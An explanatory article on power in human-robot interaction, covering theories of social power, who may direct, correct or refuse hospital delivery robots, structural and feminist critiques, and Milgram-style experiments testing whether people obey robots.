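# Power in Human-Robot Interaction: Who Can Direct, Correct or Refuse a Robot

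## What power means between people and robots

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the field that studies how people and robots communicate, share work and affect one another, all of which involve power. In practice, people and robots both give instructions, although the word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour and people still usually picture a machine that does what it is told. People send robots on errands, stop them and overrule them. Robots tell people to step aside or to take their medicine, and some researchers build robots that decline commands.

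The field has seldom studied power under that name. In April 2023, Hou, Cheon and Jung searched the papers of the main HRI conference for *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) and found four that used the term "social power". A search for "authority" found 97 papers, of which they judged 88 relevant to the power of robots. Much of the evidence is therefore in papers that use related terms, and those terms differ in meaning.

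A hospital delivery robot makes the differences easier to see. It is a motorised cabinet with locked drawers that carries medicines, samples and supplies between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. American hospitals use models such as Aethon's TUG and Diligent Robotics' Moxi, which also has an arm. The physician, the nurse, the patient, the hospital and the manufacturer all deal with the robot.

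### Power and its neighbours

Power is the capacity to influence another party, or to control outcomes that party values, whether or not anyone uses it. A ward manager who could remove her ward from the robot's schedule has power over how the nurses spend their afternoon, even if she never does so. French and Raven proposed five bases, or sources, of power: legitimate, reward, coercive, expert and referent.

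Influence is the effect of power, an actual change in someone's behavior, as when a visitor hears the robot beep and moves his chair. Hou and colleagues object to early social scientists' definition of power as influence because it confuses power with its effect. Under that definition, the manager would have no power over the schedule on days she left it alone.

Authority is power that others accept as legitimate, usually because of a role. When a pharmacist tells a technician to hold back a delivery, the technician complies because such decisions are the pharmacist's job. Status is the esteem and respect a person receives from others. Colleagues hold the lift for a senior surgeon out of respect, even though the surgeon has no authority over the lifts. Status often helps a person gain power, but it does not by itself give them access to the robot's drawers.

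Dominance is a controlling style of behaviour, and it may produce no influence at all, as when a porter shouts orders and nobody moves. The same can happen with robots. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people in a walkway met a four-legged robot that looked either dominant or submissive. They rated the submissive version as safer, and 11 of 21 participants described the dominant one more negatively. Yet when a person's path crossed the robot's, the researchers found no evidence that its appearance affected the outcome (p = 0.7). The study is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it does show that a robot can make people uneasy without measurably gaining influence.

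### Four questions about one robot

The question of who has power between people and a delivery robot has four parts: who may give it directives, who may correct or stop it, when it may refuse a person, and when a person may refuse it. These are questions of permission, which often differs from ability. A visitor can halt the robot by standing in front of it without having been given the right to do so, and a nurse who is entitled to a delivery might have no way to hurry it.

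A directive is an utterance or signal meant to get another party to do something. WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'* describes how nurses at Christiana Hospital in Delaware send the robot Moxi on errands from a touchpad on its chest and open its drawers with their badges. At Vanderbilt University's medical center, staff in central receiving choose a TUG robot's destination on a touch-screen. In both cases, the person using the screen appears to be in command.

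The hospital, however, has already decided most of what people can tell a robot to do. Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center will provide faster, safer delivery* describes three TUGs, two that run on a regular schedule and one that takes ad hoc requests. Their drawers open only for designated staff in designated places, and they carry no controlled substances. A physician outranks a nurse on most clinical matters, but if the hospital has designated only the nurse, the physician can't open the drawer. Patients have less say than either, even though they are the ones waiting for the pills. Officials at Christiana assured a worried visitor that Moxi does not interact with patients.

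The right to direct a robot can also be a burden. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* points out that hospital delivery robots need someone to assign their tasks and schedule them explicitly, and that this work can fall heavily on the "resource nurse", who allocates staff and rooms. Diligent's co-founder, Andrea Thomaz, told WHYY that she wanted to remove that step and let the electronic health record trigger the robot, so that a discharge order would set off a group of errands. A physician who signed the order would then also be directing the robot, perhaps without knowing it.

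Correction means changing or stopping what a robot is already doing. People on the ward can usually stop a delivery robot by blocking its path or pressing its emergency stop, if it has one, but someone else often has to get it out of trouble. Aethon runs a command centre in Pittsburgh around the clock, and its *A Robot's Friend in the Cloud* explains that operators there can look through a TUG's camera, read its logs and drive it by hand, often before hospital staff know that anything is wrong. In Yardi's *Medical Robots*, the company's vice president of marketing says the centre resolves over 97 percent of alerts remotely, though a figure from a marketing executive deserves some caution. For the rest, he said, the company can "dispatch one of the customer employees" to move the robot or whatever is in its way. A technician in another city may therefore direct a hospital employee to help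 the robot.

The manufacturer can also change the robot when nothing has gone wrong. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) relays the company's description of a "learning flywheel", in which experience from the whole fleet feeds a model in the cloud and comes back to the hospitals as software updates. A nurse may enter the same order in August as in May and find that the robot moves through a crowded corridor less cautiously. She still chooses the destination, but she has less power than the manufacturer over how the robot gets there. The hospital can decline to renew the contract, which gives it power over the manufacturer even if it never does so.

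Hou and colleagues note that the standard definitions of power presume actors with a will of their own, and that with a robot, that will might belong to the machine, its designers, its engineers, the researchers or its owner. This complicates any talk of what "the robot" wants. When the drawer stays shut, for example, a machine stops the physician, but the hospital made the decision.

Robot refusal, in a narrower sense, is a robot's deliberate decision not to carry out a command it has understood. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses "command rejection" in much the same way, for the immediate decision whether to carry out a particular directive. A robot that stops because its battery is flat is not refusing, and neither is a badge reader that fails to recognise a card. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition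 that includes tasks the robot cannot do, but it focuses mainly on refusals based on reasons. In one of its examples, a patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is not close by. The nurse robot goes to the patient in distress instead of fetching the water.

An override is a person's act of making a robot proceed, or stop, despite its own decision. Slavkovik and colleagues want people to have the last word in many cases, because machines are sometimes wrong, but they would not let the first patient override the robot here, since compliance would lead directly to serious harm to somebody else. This case is easy because a false alarm would only make the first patient wait a little longer. A robot that withheld a medicine on a mistaken suspicion would be a harder case. Where Slavkovik and colleagues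 do allow an override, they ask the person to show authorisation and to accept liability for what follows. A patient may be unable to do either.

People also have to decide when they may refuse a robot. Compliance means doing what was asked when refusal was possible, and obedience means complying with an order from someone or something one sees as an authority. When Moxi says "Pardon me. May I get to that spot please?", a visitor who moves has complied. Calling this obedience would require some sign that the visitor thought the robot was entitled to the space.

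People disagree about how much authority care robots should have. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) brings together three earlier studies. In one, people felt that a robot should never have the authority to judge patients. In another, participants welcomed mild pressure from a robot to do their therapeutic exercises. In the third, caregivers wanted a robot with much more authority, a neutral third party that would get the person in their care to take unwanted medication. Some imagined it speaking in the doctor's voice, which would put an absent physician's authority behind the robot's request. The caregivers wanted the robot to have the most authority, but they would not be subject to it themselves.

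Reactance, the resistance people feel when they think their freedom is being restricted, is one reason a robot's instruction can fail. "The robot can offer suggestions, but it shouldn't make decisions for me," said a participant in *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a design study of homes with several robots. Other participants were content to let a robot run parts of a task. The study describes a robot that is in charge of putting away clean tableware and has to assign the human the high shelf, which only the human can reach. Whether that is a suggestion or an order depends a good deal on what happens if the human refuses.

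### Leaders, peers and followers

Researchers often settle these matters in advance by giving the robot a role. *Robots in Groups and Teams* (Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 101 studies of robots among groups of people and sorted the robots into three roles. A leader initiates and guides an interaction, as a robot tutor does. A peer takes part much as a person would, for instance as a partner on a shared task. A follower responds to people's initiatives, follows instructions or performs a service, as a robot that delivers materials in a hospital does.

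Peers made up 46.7 percent of robot roles in laboratory studies but only 25.9 percent in the field. Sebo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of building a robot that can act as a peer in an unscripted setting. Where a robot's mistakes can have serious consequences, as in hospitals and factories, designers tend to make it a follower so that the people around it can monitor and correct it. After observing hospital units, Georgadarellis et al. (2026) similarly conclude that robots are currently best suited to auxiliary and background work.

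Hospitals have also tried robots as leaders. The Robot Report describes a small humanoid robot, a NAO, that recommended to nurses on a Boston labour ward where to move patients and which nurse to assign to a caesarean section. The resource nurse ordinarily does this work, and at that hospital coordinates ten nurses, twenty patients and twenty rooms at once. A recommendation is weaker than a command, and a nurse can turn it down. A robot's role describes its part in the interaction but not how much power comes with that part. The delivery robot, for example, is a follower both when a nurse uses its touchpad and when a technician in Pittsburgh takes the controls.

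### How researchers study it

Many experiments on these questions use the Wizard of Oz method, in which participants meet a robot they believe is autonomous while a hidden experimenter controls some or all of its behaviour. The "wizard" listens to what a participant says and chooses the robot's reply or movement. This lets researchers test how people would respond to a robot more capable than any they could build. Sebo and colleagues found the method in 32.2 percent of the studies they reviewed.

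In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a participant who obeys the robot is carrying out the decisions of a hidden human operator, the "wizard". The experiment therefore measures how people treat a machine they believe is autonomous. The result also depends on the wizard's performance. In a 2012 review of 54 such experiments, Riek found that 90.7 percent restricted what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11 percent restricted what the wizard could recognise, so most of these robots responded with a human's understanding of the conversation. Only 3.7 percent reported measuring the wizard's errors. Something similar happens outside the laboratory when a remote operator drives a TUG past staff who think it is steering itself.

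Experiments are the best way to find out whether one feature, such as a robot's rank or voice, changes what people do, because the researcher can vary that feature and keep everything else the same. They are less useful for studying habit. Of the experimental studies in Sebo and colleagues' review, 79 percent used a single session, and a nurse who meets the same robot every day may come to treat it differently from someone who meets it once.

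Theory supplies definitions and connects findings that seemed unrelated, but a theory of authority cannot by itself establish that anyone will follow a robot's orders. Simulation shows what happens when a programmed robot applies a given rule many times. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares simulated robots under several policies, including one that executes every command, to measure the harm blind obedience does. The paper also reports people's ratings of written scenes, such as one in which a supervisor orders a robot to lift a crate heavier than its rated capacity. These ratings show how people judge a refusal they read about, and a supervisor in a hurry may react less favorably to a real one.

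In fieldwork, researchers observe robots where people live and work. They can see who actually clears the corridor or calls the service desk, but too many things change at once for them to isolate a cause with much confidence. Fieldwork is also less common than the subject seems to require. It made up 16.7 percent of the human-subject studies at the 2018 HRI conference, though more than half of the group studies that Sebo and colleagues reviewed took place in the field.

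Legal documents, including statutes, technical standards and contracts, establish who may stop a robot, who must stop it, and who pays when something goes wrong. Researchers can consult them to find out whether a nurse who overrides a refusal takes on the liability that Slavkovik and colleagues say she should accept. Fieldwork is needed to learn whether night-shift staff know the rule or follow it.

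## Theories of power applied to robots

Social scientists disagree about how to define power, and the choice of definition affects what a study of robots can show. When a nurse ignores a delivery robot's request to move, by one definition the robot had no power over her, and by another it had some but she resisted it. Hou and colleagues examined which of the main definitions from social psychology still apply when one party is a machine.

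### Power over, power to and power with

"Power over" is domination, in which one party controls another. Max Weber defined power in this sense, as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. Michel Foucault's definition is also of this type, but it requires that somebody exercise the power. A hospital has power over its nurses when it can make them load a robot, and a nurse has power over the robot when she can send it to the pharmacy.

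"Power to" is empowerment, the ability to do something. Hou and colleagues mention a robot that helps nurses challenge physicians who outrank them. People often buy machines to gain this kind of power, but they don't always get it. *Beyond the Command* (Wagman and Parks, 2021) cites Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of household technology, in which the average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964, despite the washing machine. Housewives could make the machine do what they wanted, but it didn't give them more free time.

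"Power with" comes from feminist theory and means the capacity to act together, in solidarity. In robotics, it could describe people sharing decisions about a robot's design. *Feminist Human-Robot Interaction* (Winkle, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robotic "sidekick" for people who speak through a communication device. The users and the people they talk to designed it together to include the users more fully in conversation.

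It could also describe a partnership with the machine itself. Wagman and Parks propose a "social machine" that people would treat as a potential equal. They argue that roboticists usually imagine a robot as a tool, a human companion, an animal or a slave, and that these models either put the human in charge or ignore how machines differ from people and animals. They also question the assumption that humans should control machines. One of their examples is Amazon's Alexa, which has a feminine voice and does clerical work, historically done by women, on command. In their view, treating that relation as natural reinforces inequality among people.

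The concern about Alexa is reasonable, but equality with machines is a doubtful remedy. A robot runs a company's software, so a nurse who had to negotiate with a delivery robot as an equal would probably lose some control to the manufacturer. Wagman and Parks don't want to abolish tools, and they want designers to consider everyone behind a machine, including the factory workers. Their argument is a better reason to examine the commands people give machines than to stop giving them.

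### Influence, capacity and control of resources

Social psychologists have mostly studied power over others, and they have defined it in three ways. The earliest definition equated power with influence, which is its effect. French and Raven instead defined it as a capacity, the greatest influence one party could have on another. Later psychologists, including Susan Fiske and Jennifer Berdahl, defined power as relative control over outcomes that another person values, and this definition now dominates the field.

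The control definition is appealing partly because it seems to solve a puzzle about resistance, which psychologists call target volition. Suppose a robot can usually persuade a patient to exercise, but one day he decides to refuse whatever it says. The robot can no longer influence him, so under the capacity definition it no longer has power over him. But then there is no power for him to resist, which seems wrong. Under the control definition, the robot's power can outlast his decision. If his insurer pays for therapy only when the robot reports a completed session, the robot still controls something he wants, even while he refuses to exercise.

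Hou and colleagues nevertheless reject the control definition for robots. One reason is that the puzzle returns in another form, since the robot loses its power again if the patient stops caring about the money. The more serious reason is that robots may not value anything. If they don't, and power is control over what the other party values, then a robot can have power over a nurse but she can't have power over it, even though she can send it wherever she likes. Designers could make robots vulnerable and dependent on people, but that would be an odd way to save a definition. Hou and colleagues therefore define power as the capacity to influence, even though this leaves the problem of target volition.

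That drawback may be smaller than it looks. A capacity is something a party has across a range of circumstances. A porter who can lift a heavy crate doesn't lose his strength when someone bolts the crate to the floor, and a robot that persuades a patient on most mornings doesn't lose its power because it fails on one. If nothing the robot could say on any day would persuade him, it seems right to conclude that it has no power to persuade him. Control over outcomes is still worth keeping as another form of power, because the insurer in the example has a good deal of power over the patient without ever speaking to him.

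### From source to effect

Fiske and Berdahl connected the definitions in a chain. A source of power gives someone the capacity to affect others, and that capacity may then produce an effect. Suppose a patient believes that a robot knows a lot about medicines. His belief is the source. It gives the robot the capacity to change his mind about taking a tablet, and the effect is that he takes it. The chain can also stop before the effect. The robot might never mention the tablet, or the patient might believe the robot and still refuse because the tablet makes him sick.

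Researchers can manipulate a source of power and measure its effect, but they can't observe power itself, the capacity that connects the two. Hou and colleagues recommend a "safe path" of changing one of French and Raven's bases of power, measuring the influence that follows, and treating the result as evidence about power. They argue that most HRI experiments already change a source and measure an effect without considering this capacity. This would explain how the field could study power so often without naming it.

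A researcher who measures power only by its effects is in practice defining power as influence again. If participants ignore a robot, the researcher can't tell whether the robot lacked the capacity to influence them or whether something else outweighed that capacity. Varying the difficulty of the request would help, since a robot that can persuade people to do something unpleasant has more power than one that can only get them to do what they were about to do anyway.

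### The five bases in a robot

French and Raven's five bases of power are sources of one party's influence over another. Legitimate, reward and coercive power come with a position in a social structure, while referent and expert power depend on personal qualities.

Legitimate power is a right to direct others that comes from a social norm or an organisation. Researchers give it to a robot by assigning it a role, such as teacher, coach or evacuation guide. Hou and colleagues map the roles of leader, peer and follower onto legitimate power and find that most robots in HRI studies have low-power roles. They also point out that people who operate a robot dictate its behaviour rather than merely influence it. Hardly anyone has that much control over another person. A delivery robot has little legitimate power of its own, but it gains some when staff understand that it is following the hospital's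 schedule.

A robot has reward power when it controls something people want. In experiments, robots have offered gifts, money and jokes, and rewards have generally made them more influential. A robot can also control a reward without offering anything, such as when it distributes parts to an assembly team or stands in a corridor somebody needs. A delivery robot that went first to whichever ward unloaded it fastest would soon have reward power over the nurses, even if its designers didn't intend it.

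Coercive power is the ability to punish. Robots in experiments have blamed, threatened and scolded people, with mixed results. In one study that Hou and colleagues describe, a robot's punishments led people to make more mistakes. In another, a robot coach that used harsh language seemed less friendly but got people to exercise harder. Outside the laboratory, a robot can seldom punish anyone by itself. If a manager reprimands an employee because a robot recorded that he skipped a session, the coercive power belongs to the manager.

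Expert power comes from real or apparent skill, knowledge or experience. Paepcke and Takayama changed how competent people thought a robot was by changing only its description. The gap between real and apparent expertise can be dangerous. A robot that navigates a hospital perfectly may have no information about drug doses, and a patient might not realize this.

Referent power comes from qualities that make others admire someone and identify with them. Hou and colleagues extend it to a robot's likeability, politeness, gaze, height and similarity to the user. This puts a large share of HRI research under one heading, perhaps too much. They acknowledge that likeability is a milder form of charisma, but a patient can be fond of a small robot without admiring it or wanting to take its advice. People in one study described a very short service robot as "servile, obedient, and submissive". If every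 pleasant quality counts as referent power, finding that people listened to a pleasant robot explains little about why they did.

The bases of power also overlap. A robot's gaze can make it likeable and show where it is about to reach, so it may add to both referent and expert power. The caregivers who imagined a care robot speaking in the doctor's voice wanted it to have both legitimate and expert power.

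### Two experiments reinterpreted

Hou and colleagues apply the theory to two seemingly unrelated experiments published twelve years apart. Powers and Kiesler varied a robot's voice and face. A male voice made the robot seem more knowledgeable, a short chin made it seem more sociable, and both made people more likely to take its advice. Lucas and colleagues varied whether a robot made mistakes and when it chatted with people. Mistakes reduced the robot's influence. Friendly conversation after a mistake could repair trust, but before a mistake it could reduce the robot's influence.

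Both experiments manipulated two of French and Raven's bases of power, expert and referent. The voice and the mistakes changed how expert the robot seemed, while the chin and the conversation changed how appealing it was. The effects are also similar, since taking a robot's advice is one way of being open to its persuasion. Together, the experiments suggest that the two bases interact. Hou and colleagues conclude that referent power without expert power may backfire, so a designer who makes an unreliable robot more charming could reduce its influence.

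This is a useful hypothesis, but the two experiments don't establish it. In the relevant comparison, the robot made a mistake whether the conversation came before or after, so a lack of expert power can't by itself explain why the timing mattered. A friendly start may raise expectations that the mistake then disappoints, but French and Raven's list doesn't account for the order of events. Hou and colleagues also assigned the bases of power after the results were known. Researchers could test the hypothesis better by running a new experiment that varies competence and likeability separately, and predicting the result beforehand.

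A male voice is no evidence that a robot's advice is good, so the robot's apparent expertise presumably came from listeners' beliefs about men. Those beliefs don't always have an effect. Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a study in which people judged the humanoid robot Pepper equally competent at a range of jobs whether the researchers presented it as male or female. But in another experiment, where robots challenged gender stereotypes, the results suggested that male-presenting robots might be more persuasive. The experimenters thought this probably reflected societies in which men's voices carry more power. If they are right, a robot's expert power depends partly on what a society believes about gender, and a theory that covers only the robot and its user leaves out that source of power.

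### How much of the field concerns power

Many other HRI studies could be reinterpreted this way. Hou and colleagues searched the conference papers for "social power", "authority" and three other terms, and the full counts roughly indicate how many studies use the vocabulary of power.

| Search term | Papers found | Papers they judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| "Power" in the title or abstract | 31 | 16 |
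| "Social power" | 4 | 4 |
| "Authority" | 97 | 88 |
| "Dominance" | 76 | 32 |
| "Status" together with "power" | 75 | 49 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the search for "power" covered only titles and abstracts while the search for "social power" covered whole papers. They also can't be added up, since one paper may appear in several rows. Most of the excluded papers were on unrelated topics, such as power wheelchairs, batteries and arm dominance. Hou and colleagues also left out nine papers on authority, which mainly concerned institutional authority. The count for authority therefore covers research on the power of robots and is a poor measure of how often researchers have studied the institutions around them.

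### What is special about robots

Theories of power between people leave out some things that matter with robots, such as how human the robot seems. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people work better with humanlike robots than with mechanical ones, and that they find a teammate more likeable, intelligent and creative if they believe it is human. But a more humanlike robot is not always more influential. Robots that look almost human can unsettle people (the "uncanny valley"), and a robot with many humanlike social cues can provoke reactance.

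A robot's level of autonomy also affects the balance of power. Engineers routinely lower a robot's autonomy by changing a setting, which nobody can do to another person. People generally prefer to stay in control, for instance by deciding when a robot should help. When a robotic drawer acted too proactively, people could feel that their social status had fallen relative to the drawer's. Still, some people are willing to give up control to a robot that does the job very well. It is not yet known how efficient a robot must be to make up for the feeling of losing power.

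Hou and colleagues use "creator power" for the feeling of having personally given a robot power. The closest human parallel is perhaps a parent's relationship with a child. Sun and Sundar found that people judged a robot more favourably if they had assembled it themselves, because assembling it gave them a sense of ownership and accomplishment. The name is a little misleading, because the finding is about how people feel about a robot rather than what they can make it do. Someone who builds a robot from a kit may feel like its creator while the manufacturer keeps control of the software.

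Robots may also gain influence differently from people. Among people, authority and dominance usually go with power, but people tend to prefer robots that seem less powerful, and a robot that asserts authority can provoke reactance. A robot that seems vulnerable may be more persuasive. Hou and colleagues see a danger in this, because a cute robot could manipulate people who would have resisted a bossy one, and the social norms that restrain powerful people don't restrain robots in the same way.

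### Power as a social structure

Winkle and colleagues instead follow Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism*, which uses "power" for "the current configuration of structural privilege and structural oppression". Some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems around them, and others are at a disadvantage because the designers didn't have them in mind. Gender is one of these structures, along with race, class, ability and others. French and Raven's power is a capacity that one party has over another, whereas this definition describes how advantages are distributed across a society, so a researcher can use both without contradiction.

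One of Winkle and colleagues' examples is Shudu Gram, a computer-generated fashion model who looks like a Black woman. They think Shudu's appearance matters less than the fact that a white Australian man makes money from the character, in an industry with a history of racial and gender bias. Changing the character's face would not change that, and for the same reason they warn against reducing feminist HRI to giving robots unconventional gender cues.

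They also drew a diagram of the people and organisations involved in a robot, from the first research grant to its deployment. The arrow from the user back to the robot is dashed because users can adapt a robot to their needs but have limited control over whether an organisation deploys it or when the organisation removes it. They cite workers in Amazon's warehouses as an example of this inequality. Similarly, a nurse who has full use of a delivery robot's touchpad can send it to the pharmacy but probably can't have it returned to the manufacturer.

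The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins developed a more detailed account, the matrix of domination, which describes how oppression based on race, class, gender and other categories operates together in four domains. The structural domain consists of laws and institutions, and the disciplinary domain consists of the rules and monitoring through which organisations apply them. The cultural (or hegemonic) domain contains the ideas that make an arrangement seem normal, and the interpersonal domain contains everyday encounters. For a hospital's delivery robot, the contract with the manufacturer is structural and the list of badges that open the drawers is disciplinary. The assumption that a nurse will naturally stop to help a stuck robot is cultural, and what happens between the nurse and the robot in the corridor is interpersonal. *From Actuators to Action*, by Zhu, Lucena and colleagues, describes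 how the roboticist Tom Williams uses the matrix to argue that roboticists have power in all four domains, although HRI research usually discusses only the interpersonal one.

In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) apply the matrix to blame. When a robot makes an error, people may blame the robot or whoever is using it, even if the designer or manufacturer is at fault. Programming the robot to apologise may smooth the interaction, but it also draws attention to the machine and away from the company. Stedtler and Leventi also expect blame to fall unevenly on people. Because many people expect women to be caring, they might criticise a woman who doesn't help a struggling robot but excuse a man who doesn't. Stedtler and Leventi call for experiments to test this prediction. They cite related evidence, including a study in which men liked male robots that rejected morally questionable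 commands but did not like female robots that did so.

### Who owns the robot?

Users can ask about ownership more easily than about any other part of the structure, although they may mean different things by it. For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held three workshops in Cambridge about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, twelve attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors did a short exercise with a robot, and the others watched a video of one. All of them filled in a worksheet on ethical issues and discussed it.

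The researchers grouped the responses under four questions: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, who it is built for and with, who owns the robot and its data, and why anyone should use a robot at all. Some answers were about the robot itself. One festival visitor preferred the smaller of two robots because the bigger one seemed more masculine and "looked down on me".

The academics were more concerned with who would provide the robot. They said they would not use it if their employer had access to the data, because they would feel watched. They also worried that an employer might require them to use it, so that they would have to "perform a type of wellness" and the robot would help to silence them. Participants thought this might be different if a healthcare provider owned the robot and the data, which Axelsson and colleagues take to suggest greater trust in the existing protections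 for health care. A wellbeing robot may not qualify for those protections, because wellness applications are less clearly regulated than medical devices, which face strict rules.

Participants often said "robot ownership" when they meant ownership of the data, which Axelsson and colleagues interpret as a gap in people's understanding of how these systems work. This confusion could harm users. An employee might own the robot on her desk while a software company stores everything she says to it and her employer reads a summary. Owning the robot would then give her very little power over what happened to her words.

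The study can't show how many employees would refuse such a robot, because the relevant group consisted of four academics who had seen the robot only on video. But it found that these participants judged the same robot differently depending on who was behind it, which an experiment on voices or faces would miss.

### Can an interpersonal theory include the owner?

The wellbeing robot is a good test of the objection that an interpersonal account of power leaves out owners and institutions. A change of owner may affect people's willingness to talk to the robot, even though its appearance, voice and competence stay the same. A researcher who looked for the source of power only in the robot's features could not explain such a change.

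Hou and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that HRI research has treated power as mainly interpersonal, and they call for work that draws on sociology and feminism. They start with interaction largely for practical reasons. It suits the behavioural methods that the field already uses, and designers can change it. An engineer can give a robot a different voice fairly quickly, for example, but can't do much about patriarchy or renegotiate a hospital's contracts.

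Some evidence suggests that changing an interaction with a robot can have effects beyond that interaction. Hipólito and colleagues describe a video in which a female-presenting robot encourages students to study robotics and a boy responds with a sexist insult. In different versions, the robot refuses to respond, argues that gender-balanced teams build better robots, or insults him back. Swedish schoolgirls found the robot that argued more credible, while boys' ratings did not differ between versions. In a later study, adults in Sweden, Japan and the United States also found that robot more credible, regardless of their gender. The evidence that it changed anyone's beliefs is weaker. Boys who had watched it were less likely to agree that girls find computer science harder, but the researchers did not find the same result in adults.

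Designers can change more than the interaction, so the practical reply is wrong if it implies otherwise. Engineers can decide whether recordings stay on the robot or go to an employer's server, and whether the user can delete them. Senior researchers choose their robots and collaborators, although Winkle and colleagues point out that a PhD student may have no say in which robot to use. Designers can also involve users before an organisation has settled on a robot. Winkle and colleagues favour this partly because the alternatives are risky. Designers who build on current practice may preserve harmful norms, and those who set out to improve society may impose their own values on everyone else.

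An interpersonal theory can also include the robot's owner if researchers stop assuming that the robot is the party with power. When an employer requires staff to attend wellbeing sessions, the employer has the legitimate and coercive power, and the robot delivers the request. French and Raven's bases describe this relationship adequately. They are less useful for a stereotype, which influences people without belonging to anyone, or for a patient who never meets the robot but loses a human helper after the hospital buys it. Structural accounts explain such cases better.

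Theories of power are not much help in predicting what a particular person will do when a robot asks her to move. A nurse who had no say in whether her hospital bought the robot might obey it or ignore it all day, and researchers have to watch her to find out.

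## Experiments in which a robot gives the orders

Researchers testing whether people will obey a robot have mostly adapted a procedure that the psychologist Stanley Milgram used at Yale University and published in 1963. Milgram wanted to see how far ordinary people would go in hurting somebody because an authority told them to. In the robot studies, an authority also tells participants to carry on when they want to stop, but most of these studies use a task that is boring rather than harmful.

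### Milgram's procedure and its milder versions

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes three people in each session. The "experimenter" and the "learner" worked for Milgram, and only the "teacher" was a real participant, who believed he was just assisting. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to give him what seemed to be an electric shock, each stronger than the last. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a set of "prods", such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

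In Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 men went to the last of the shock machine's 30 levels. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) points out that the experimenter had no special power to enforce his commands. In French and Raven's terms, he had legitimate power but no coercive power.

The prods make the procedure useful for studying robots. If a participant says she wants to stop, then carries on after the robot tells her to, the robot has probably influenced her.

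Researchers can no longer run Milgram's full procedure for ethical reasons, as Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues explain in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, such studies may now go only as far as 150 volts, the first ten of Milgram's 30 levels, and the organisers must look after participants' mental state afterwards. Psychologists call this version "obedience lite". They can still use it to compare situations. Doliński, for example, tested 40 people in each of four conditions and found that the experimenter's physical presence increased obedience while the learner's reduced it.

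Other researchers remove the victim and give participants a very dull task, such as renaming computer files. This is easier to justify, but it also removes the moral conflict. Participants who continue against their own wishes waste their own time, whereas Milgram's participants believed they were hurting somebody else. A robot that can get people to continue a dull task may not be able to get them to hurt someone.

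### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues ran the first of the Manitoba experiments, named here after the University of Manitoba in Canada, and reported it in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013). Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, also describe it in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants changed file extensions from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce data for a machine learning system, in a session that could last 80 minutes. The researchers told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had provided enough data.

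Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. When someone tried to quit, the experimenter, human or robot, began with "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the prods became more demanding, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." A participant who still insisted after that could stop. If a participant gave in but later tried to quit again, the prods started over.

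When a human gave the orders, 86 percent of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent when a Nao robot did. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), a technical report on the same experiment, describes people as less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human. The gap of 40 percentage points does not fit the claim in *Aye, robot* (2014), an article on the University of Manitoba's news site, UM Today, that people would obey robots "as predictably as you would a human". Still, more participants obeyed the Nao than expected by Young and Cormier, who thought people would more or less ignore it.

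People also argued with the robot. They proposed compromises, and many pointed out that the researchers had said they could leave, but then went on renaming files. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken. Young and Cormier take the arguing as a sign that people treated the robot like a person. The participants may also have been looking for the rule that would let them go, as callers do with an automated telephone line.

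IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that this was a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which an operator in the next room controlled the robot. The researchers told participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which gave the operator a chance to react. They also made its replies less varied than the human's, because they thought people would expect this of a robot. The two experimenters therefore differed in how well they could hold a conversation, as well as in whether they were human or robot. A robot that answered objections better might have persuaded more people to continue the task.

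*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work with a series of experiments that compared a robot with a human experimenter, with a robot that participants believed somebody was controlling remotely, and with robots of other shapes. About half the participants under a robot continued after saying that they wanted to stop (46 percent for the Nao, 38 percent for a disc-shaped robot and 50 percent for a computer server), compared with 86 percent under the human. The figures for the Nao and the human match those from 2013, so they are probably the same data and not an independent confirmation.

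Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body or apparent autonomy on obedience. They suggest that obedience may be more closely related to how much authority people think the robot has. This is plausible, but obeying the robot could also lead people to attribute authority to it. Someone who has spent 80 minutes renaming files on the orders of a disc-shaped robot has a reason to decide afterwards that it was in charge.

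### A robot coach

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) used a task that people might have a reason to continue. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach told them how many they had got right. They expected a test and were supposed to practise until they felt ready for it. When they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising. By the fourth request, it admitted that their performance was sufficient but called it "absolutely essential" to continue. The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test.

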